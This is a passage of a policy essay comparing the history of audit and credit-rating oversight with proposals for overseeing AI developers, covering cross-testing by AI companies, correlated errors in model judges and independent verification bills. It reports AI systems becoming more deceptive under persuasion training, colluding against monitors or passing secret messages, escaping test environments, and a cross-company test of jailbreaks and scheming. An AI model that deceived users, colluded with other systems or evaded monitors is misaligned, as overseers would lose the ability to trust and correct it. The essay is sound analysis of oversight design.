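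Each firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to object, and the board can then remove findings. The firm can also appeal to the SEC. Kramer suspects, though he admits he is speculating, that the board dropped some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected. He quotes a law firm that advised in July that "there has never been a better time" to challenge findings. The law keeps the drafts secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the published reports. Kramer also notes that the board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, whose rate fell the most, and that neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about EY.

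The fault rate fell by much less in audits of brokerage firms, which often use a different set of auditors. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported faults in 66 percent of the audits inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before. The new board was therefore willing to publish harsh findings, at least about less powerful firms.

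Most likely, the Big Four's audits did improve, but nobody outside the board and the firms can tell how much of the fall from 20 to 8 percent reflects better audits. A company's audit committee could find out more, because its auditor is allowed to show it the draft findings.

### The board's position now

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed that provision, so the board can still register and inspect audit firms, set their standards, fine them and bar them from auditing listed companies. But the SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its rules and budget, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the members.

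The SEC cut the 2026 budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) by 9.4 percent to $362 million and its chair's pay by 52 percent (CFO Dive). The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, but the SEC has not yet approved it (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The board's penalties in auditing cases totaled $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the 2020 to 2024 average (JD Supra, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). These penalties, for the whole industry, equaled about two-thirds of what Enron alone paid Andersen for auditing in 2000.

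Some of the board's recent decisions point towards lighter supervision. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it has also set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). A new standard on how firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the SEC gave its final approval in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

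The chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to build inspections around that standard. He told CFO Brew that inspectors would look mainly at each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to check how it works. This could catch problems that a review of single audits would miss. An inspector who had studied Andersen's system, for example, might have noticed how little power its specialists had over the Houston office. But a system can look sound on paper. Andersen's looked sound to the partners who decided to keep Enron as a client, and only a close look at the Enron files would have proved them wrong.

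## Whether competing AI providers would check one another

Congress set up the PCAOB because audit firms had not reliably exposed one another's mistakes. Some AI researchers hope that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will check one another more reliably. If one company's model misled its users, a rival's model might expose this, and the users could switch.

### Giving AI systems opposing jobs

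Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people can get reliable answers from AI systems without trusting any of them. (He is not the Drexler who studied private ratings with Polacek.) He is answering the common objection that if AI systems became much more capable than people, they might all conspire, making it useless to check one with another.

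Drexler replies that collusion needs favourable conditions, which designers can remove. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others did, especially if the scheme can survive when one of them refuses to join. He would split a large task among many different systems with opposing jobs. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry it out in small steps, and others would monitor the work. The designers would limit which systems could communicate, and would give each system one problem at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, so that it could not return a favour.

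Suppose a deceptive answer gets through only if every critic keeps quiet, and each critic has a 20 percent chance of objecting. If the critics act independently, ten of them will all keep quiet about 11 percent of the time, and twenty only about 1 percent. If they are copies that always behave alike, the chance stays at 80 percent no matter how many there are.

Drexler describes an arrangement that somebody designs, but a market doesn't give companies opposing jobs or stop them from watching one another. The rating agencies before 2008 met most of his conditions for easy collusion. Only three were large, they all used the same loan data, they rated one deal after another, and bankers could tell each agency what the others would accept. Yet nobody has shown that they conspired. They gave bad ratings because they made similar mistakes and relaxed their standards to keep clients, and a ban on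 collusion wouldn't have prevented either.

### Biases that cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that comes closer to describing a market. A user has to make a decision, and several AI models know relevant facts that the user does not. Each provider has its own aims and fixes in advance how its model will behave in conversation, as a company does when it releases a model. The user knows how each model behaves, consults them and then decides. Under certain conditions, the user does about as well as with a single model that fully shared the user's aims, even though no such model exists.

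The main condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' aims, with no negative weights, must come close to the user's aims:

*w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u*

Here *u* is how much the user values each possible outcome; *U₁*, *U₂* and so on are how much each provider values it; the *w*s are the weights; and *c* is a constant. The guarantee weakens as the match gets worse.

For example, a farmer asks two AI advisers how much fertilizer to buy. Both providers care about the farmer's profit, but each also has a sponsor. The first provider's sponsor makes fertilizer, so the provider gains 2 points for every tonne the farmer buys. The second provider's sponsor sells a substitute, so the provider loses 1 point per tonne. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the biases cancel (1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0), leaving only the farmer's aim. If the biases were +2 and +1 instead, no weights could cancel them,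 because both favor buying more fertilizer.

Suppose the farmer is about to buy two tonnes too many, which would reduce profit by 1 point. The table shows how each kind of provider would fare if its model told the farmer the truth.

| Provider's bias per tonne | Farmer's gain | Effect of selling two tonnes less | Total for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
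| −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

If the two providers' biases are +2 and −1, the second provider gains by speaking up, and the farmer learns the truth. If the biases are +2 and +1, both providers prefer to keep quiet.

The same reasoning applies whenever a weighted combination of the providers' aims matches the user's. Anything that helps the user also raises that combination, so at least one provider gains from it. The providers therefore can't all prefer to keep the user ignorant. This holds even if the user doesn't know the weights.

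Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours its sponsor's drug, but since each drug has only one maker, the biases cancel when all the companies take part. They would not cancel if some patients needed no drug, because every sponsor would gain from some prescriptions and none would gain when the doctor prescribed nothing. The models' average advice would still favour prescribing.

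The theorem is about AI advisers, so applying it to rating agencies is an inference. Issuers chose and paid all three large agencies, so all three had a reason to favour high grades. Their biases were in the same direction, like +2 and +1, so they could not cancel, and another agency paid by issuers would only have added one more. Egan-Jones, which investors paid, had less reason to please issuers, and S&P's ratings seemed to improve after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. That fits the theorem, although some of Egan-Jones's customers apparently wanted generous grades too.

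In another version of the model, the user tries all the advisers and then deals only with the best one, as a company might when it signs a contract with a single AI provider. The user still does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. But the user chooses the adviser, whereas issuers, not investors, chose the rating agencies. The user must also be able to tell how much each adviser helps, which investors could rarely do with AAA ratings.

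Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is realistic. They gave a language model a set of instructions to stand in for a person's values, had a model reword the instructions 100 times, and compared the resulting judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mix of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single version. This is a fairly easy test, because rewordings of one text probably differ from it in all directions, whereas companies' commercial biases may not. Real people's answers to opinion surveys provide better evidence. On many questions, a mix of models again came closer to a person's views than any single model did.

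The theorem deals with biased aims rather than mistaken beliefs. In the model, all the advisers have the same information, and Collina and colleagues compare the user's result with what a well-meaning adviser could achieve using that information. If every adviser had concluded from history that house prices never fall nationwide, they could all honestly recommend the mortgage securities of 2006.

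### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined what happens when AI models compete for people's approval. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model, playing 20 characters, chose between the two messages and gave reasons. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages on the winning ones.

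El and Zou measured success by how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50 percent would be a tie. They also had another model check how often the messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation. The paper's abstract pairs some gains with deception figures from a different training method, so the table uses only the method El and Zou call text feedback, in which the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

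| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was on social media, where Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's rate on the same task fell, so the training does not always make a model less honest. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

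In these experiments, the characters in the audience chose the winner. They saw only the messages, not the facts behind them, and rewarded whatever persuaded them. Letting users choose therefore does not by itself keep a model honest. A model trained this way learns to please whoever picks the winner, as a rating agency caters to an issuer. The theorem, by contrast, assumes that the user knows how helpful each adviser is.

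The increases were mostly small in absolute terms. Qwen's sales pitches, for example, went from about nine deceptive messages per thousand to 13. Providers of larger models may also train against deception more thoroughly. Neither competitor could see or answer the other's message, so the experiment could not show whether a rival would have exposed the false claims.

### Mistakes that competing models share

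A rival can expose a mistake only if it does not make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

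Models will naturally agree on some answers marked wrong, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and the official answer may occasionally be wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. So competition to build better models may make their remaining errors more alike.

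Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. It underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

A natural remedy is to pair models from different makers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from very small to very large. They asked how often two models both accept a false claim, which depends on how often each is wrong and how closely their errors are linked:

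*both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models. The correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who read the models' verdicts from their internal activity.

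| False claims each model accepts | Correlation of errors | Both models accept | First model's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |

Using models from different families helps a little in this example, but making both models more accurate helps far more. In the actual data, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they came from different families. Under another way of reading the models' verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A second opinion is still useful, though far from independent, because the second model catches at least half of the first one's errors in every row of the table.

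Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both firmly accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look the same as correct ones. This method therefore detects fewer of a model's errors if the model has been trained to be consistent.

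Large panels of models also make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. By the usual formula for averaging equally correlated errors, a correlation of about 0.44 would produce that result. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only as much information as about 2.3 independent judges.

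More recent models seem to share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five AI judges' verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and other texts with people's verdicts. Two of the judges, Jev and Decider, output probabilities instead of text. The other three were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. When Jev was most confident and wrong, these three gave the same verdict 96 percent of the time, although independent errors would have matched only about half the time. For Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5 percent. More expensive models from the same three companies also made these errors.

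Some of these "errors" may be differences in grading style, since most of the judges were consistently harsher than the human graders. Even so, a user who saw four AI judges from four companies agree would probably be too confident in their judgment, much as the owners of CDOs with two AAA ratings were.

### Whether AI systems would side with one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, reject using AI systems to control one another. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* they compare this to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in rival factions, and the children reward anyone who reports a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the city's treasure chest for themselves.

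Choosing the monitors is also difficult. A monitor must be clever enough to detect other systems' deception, but not so clever that it might betray people itself. The danger would be greatest just before people gained lasting control over AI, because that would be misaligned systems' last chance to act.

An informer does better by reporting a plot if

*reward for reporting > chance the plot succeeds × informer's share of the gains*

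If an AI's share of a successful plot would be worth 1,000 times the reward for reporting it, the AI does better by reporting only if the plot has less than a 0.1 percent chance of success. Drexler aims to keep that chance close to zero by designing the setup so that a plot would need many different systems that can barely communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that designers could restrict communication this way. They say that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages.

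They also disagree about what the systems would be like. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine systems with lasting goals, which would gain from taking control. Drexler proposes systems that answer each question without remembering earlier ones. His argument is therefore stronger for today's question-answering models than for AI agents, which work on their own for hours and keep track of what they have done. The history of auditors and rating agencies is little help in settling this dispute, because those firms were never in a position to seize control.

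### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could complete the tests.

OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4:

- They were the best of all the models tested at obeying an operator's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them.
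- They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models at resisting "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- In tests for invented facts, they declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more.
- In tests for scheming, which involves deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden aim, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best.

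Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly how readily they helped with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that these two models and o4-mini sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned.

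OpenAI and Anthropic each published criticism of the other's products, along with some praise that made their own products look worse by comparison. Large audit firms' reviews of one another before 2002 were much less useful to the public, and Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review in the year Enron collapsed. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests covered unusual situations that its own tests had not. But it also said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so it is unclear how much either company learned.

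The tests had other limits. They covered only models already on sale, so they could not delay a dangerous release. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, partly because it had written some of the tests around its own models' weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, errors by the automatic grader made the Claude models look worse than o3, although they did about equally well. Each company also depended on the other for access, and Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use.

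The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to a new agreement. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement they discussed earlier in the year would have been legally binding and would again have covered only released models, and neither company would have kept the other's data.

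Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a third-hand account on an investment site, that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that such deals are fragile because a company that lets a rival probe its model reveals the model's weaknesses, and the rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Ehsan adds that a warning would create a written record. Elon Musk, who supports such tests, said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised an alarm, "the liability in that case would be enormous."

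That fear may discourage companies from agreeing to tests, but it would also give them a reason to take a rival's warning seriously. Coffee similarly argued that auditors have more reason to be careful than rating agencies because investors can sue them. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably can't remain voluntary, since a company can avoid the written record by refusing to take part.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a reported plan for a joint standards body modelled on the one American brokers run for themselves. Shared standards might improve everyone's tests, but they could also make the companies more likely to miss the same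 problems.

### Asking several providers the same question

A user of AI can get a second opinion far more easily than an investor can. If an audit costs $500,000, a second one costs about the same, and the company has to open its books to another firm. Rao and Callison-Burch had each of three general-purpose models make about 5,000 judgments. At list prices, each model's full set of judgments cost between roughly $2 for the cheapest model and $20 for the most expensive. Asking three providers about a contract or a medical symptom will cost very little more than asking one, and the user will see at once whether the answers disagree.

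A user who asks several AI providers the same question gets every answer directly, whereas an issuer that shops for ratings keeps investors from seeing the ones it dislikes. Many people pay for AI themselves, as investors did when they bought Moody's manuals, so a provider that misleads them may lose their business.

How far competition keeps AI providers honest depends on whether users can recognise a bad answer. They can run a program to see whether it works, or look up a source that a model cites. These quick checks resemble the engineers' repeat measurements in Gujarat, which helped keep the pollution auditors honest. A forecast of house prices ten years from now is more like a credit rating, because users learn it was wrong only after the damage is done. If all the providers give the same forecast, users may not suspect a problem.

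Some users do not want the truth. Both companies tested each other's models for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them, and OpenAI said reducing it was already a major effort. Cheap second opinions also make it easier for a user who wants reassurance to ask five models and believe the most agreeable one. This is a form of opinion shopping, and it puts the user in a similar position to an insurer that benefits from a generous grade.

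Many people are also judged by AI systems they did not choose, such as job applicants screened by a model the employer picked. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had picked its interviewees independently and at random, the share would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, so shared errors explain only part of the difference. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, there is a good chance that other employers' models will make the same mistake, and the applicant can't switch to another provider.

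Users who compare answers also learn nothing about a company's unreleased models or how carefully it tested the released ones. They would need someone with access to the company's records and systems to find out. A rival is an awkward choice because it could profit from what it learned, so developers have begun to turn to outside auditors.

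## Who should choose and pay the auditors of AI developers

An outside auditor with access to a developer's records can find problems that users and rivals cannot see. But under most American proposals, the developer would choose and pay that auditor.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

Under the leading proposals, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify that AI developers meet safety standards. The government would set the outcome, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and the IVOs would work out how to test for it. IVOs would compete for developers' business.

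Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to account, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned the idea into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI (the most capable models) less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep improving their tests.

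In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the nonprofit Fathom compares an independent verification organization (IVO) to a crash-test laboratory, because it would test the models as well as the company's paperwork. Fathom wants these tests to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary tests better than the compulsory ones.

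The history of credit ratings supports that distinction. A developer that buys verification to win over doubtful customers is like the safe insurers that paid S&P for a stricter second rating, because it gains only if those customers trust the verifier. A developer that needs a certificate to stay in business is more like an issuer that needs an investment-grade rating, and it will probably prefer whichever IVO asks for least. Yet when a bill in Congress combined compulsory checks with competing verifiers, Fathom praised it for creating a competitive market in which verifiers are accountable for real-world results.

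### Where the proposals stand

The table shows what Congress and four states had done by the end of November 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describe most of the state laws.

| Place | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Passed in April 2026 | Tells a state commission to study licensing, so a bill could follow in early 2027 |
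| Connecticut | Passed in May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois | Signed in July 2026 | Requires major developers to have an independent audit every year |
| California | Signed in September 2026 | Gives the state until January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs, but does not require anyone to hire one |
| US Congress | Introduced in July 2026 | Would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO |

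An earlier version of California's SB 813, described by AI Frontiers, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed lets a court consider an audit but does not require it to accept the audit's conclusion, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). That makes a lenient audit less valuable to a developer. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that a software trade association opposed them because it feared a separate set of rules for one state.

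Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). He also asked experts whether developers should have to let an IVO work permanently inside their laboratories. An on-site auditor would notice problems sooner, but may become reluctant to criticise a developer's staff after working alongside them for years.

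In November the state released recommendations for compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and Hadfield was one of the four expert advisers (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If testing becomes compulsory, who chooses the tester will matter much more than it does under SB 813.

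### How the federal bill would work

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after the House sent it to committee. OpenAI earlier proposed that developers hire auditors who would not need a government licence, but it now backs the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

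The bill's IVO requirement applies to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

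Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh such a risk, and each would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence. A developer could therefore shop for the IVO whose methods suited its model, much as issuers shopped for ratings.

The bill does give IVOs several advantages that auditors and rating agencies lacked:

- The developer must show its IVO unredacted records and let it examine its systems. S&P, by contrast, took much of its information on trust.
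- The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot bury a bad one.
- The government can order another assessment to check the findings, much as engineers repeated the pollution auditors' readings in Gujarat.
- An IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the fault and the developer failed to carry out an adequate remedy.

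### What the bills leave to the developer

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The federal bill has a similar rule for a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, and it bars the developer and that auditor from having a financial interest in each other. For IVOs, it requires the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days after the bill becomes law.

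A fixed fee removes only part of the reward for leniency. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer. If an honest but harsh report leads the developer to hire another IVO the next year, the first IVO still loses that income. The bill's section on verification does not stop a developer from switching, although the department's rules could.

The threat of losing a licence gives IVOs a reason to be careful, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal quickly which IVOs are careless. Suppose each IVO verifies ten models, and each model has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe if the IVO is careful and a 2 percent chance if it is careless. A careful IVO has about a 61 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and a careless one has about a 36 percent chance. Smaller failures offer more evidence. Newsom's office counted dozens of recent incidents in which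 models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and the federal bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours. A regulator that investigated such incidents could judge IVOs sooner than investors could judge AAA ratings.

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. One practical reason for this protection is that few testing organisations could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and the fear of a lawsuit might keep them out of the market. But Coffee thought liability made auditors more careful than rating agencies, and the bill would treat IVOs like rating agencies in this respect.

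### Stricter independence rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, a waiting period for people moving between developers and audit firms, and a body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they know the practical problems but might also gain from compulsory audits.

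Disclosing who pays the auditors would probably achieve little on its own, because investors already knew who paid the rating agencies. Certification and compulsory rotation did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest while the plants still hired them. Standard contract terms could do more if they made it hard for developers to dismiss an auditor after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

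### Letting someone else assign the auditor

In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in several fields in *Outsider Oversight*. They drew on the Gujarat experiment to argue that the company under audit should not choose or pay its AI auditors. For example, five developers could each pay $30 million a year into a fund, and a public body could assign their auditors and pay them from it. An auditor that criticised one developer would not lose its share of the $150 million.

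Some recent proposals contain parts of this plan. Fathom reports that Anthropic favours pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers jointly controlled the fund, they could still favour lenient auditors.

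Assigned auditors may also become lazy, so they need a reason to look for faults. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova and colleagues warned against relying on the obvious reward, a bounty for each fault found. In their model of competing private regulators, developers learn how hard each regulator looks for faults and behave accordingly.

Suppose a thorough inspection costs an IVO $2 million more than a superficial one, and the government pays a $10 million bounty for each serious fault. A developer that expects a thorough inspection fixes its faults first, so the thorough IVO finds nothing and is $2 million worse off than a careless one.

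Bova and colleagues would instead pay every regulator except those that missed something they should have caught. In the example, both IVOs would start with a $10 million fee. The careless IVO's client cuts corners, and if the government discovers this half the time, the IVO keeps $5 million on average. The thorough IVO keeps $8 million after its extra costs. The thorough IVO earns more as long as the government discovers more than a fifth of the missed faults, so this plan depends on repeat checks too.

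### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers' essay proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of certificates that developers buy. An insurer would assess a developer before covering it and would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger. The insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse coverage.

Life insurers also had their own money at stake, yet they used inflated private ratings to reduce the capital they had to hold. An AI insurer that sets premiums using its own assessment of a developer has no such reason to be lenient, but it would if regulators cut its capital requirement whenever an IVO gave the developer a good grade.

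An insurer also cares only about the losses it would have to pay for:

*yearly value of better safeguards to the insurer = fall in the chance of disaster × amount the insurer would pay*

Suppose better safeguards cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The safeguards prevent $160 million of expected harm a year. If the developer's insurance policy covers only the first $1 billion, they save the insurer an expected $8 million a year, so it will not spend more than that on making the developer safer. If the insurer has only $500 million to pay claims, or if courts would hold the developer responsible for only that much, the saving falls to $4 million.

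Compulsory insurance could also lead developers to shop for the cheapest policy. An insurer with little capital could charge low premiums for years and go bankrupt after a disaster. Regulators could prevent this by requiring more capital, but they would then have to estimate the risk themselves, which supporters of private verification think governments do badly.

Insurers can make the same mistake as everyone else. By 2008 AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of CDO securities, and the US government had to rescue it.

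An insurer is therefore most likely to be strict about harms that happen often and that it can pay for in full, such as fraud or bad medical advice, as long as no rule rewards it for grading generously. For catastrophes, having its own money at risk is a much weaker guarantee that it will be strict. Insurers also may not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies.

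### The shortage of independent auditors

All of these plans need people who can examine a frontier model without depending on its developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator that needs the company's help may hesitate to offend it, and a related model may miss the same things, though neither fact shows that METR was lenient. The European Union has tried another source of expertise, appointing 60 independent experts in June.

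Auditing AI developers is also difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are hard to build. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

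Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. Requiring them to wait a long time before becoming auditors would worsen the shortage of qualified auditors, but after a short wait they might still hope to return to a developer. SB 813 addresses the lack of outside expertise partly by putting engineers from competing AI companies on the groups that advise the state on standards for IVOs. Their knowledge is useful, but this also lets developers influence the standards for their own auditors.

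The federal bill lets an IVO subcontract work to specialists. That would let IVOs share scarce experts, but if every IVO hired the same few, their assessments could all contain the same mistakes. If there were very few IVOs, the government might hesitate to take away a licence. The bill requires a yearly report on whether IVOs have enough capacity and are independent of the industry. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client, so a shortage of independent auditors could delay the whole system.
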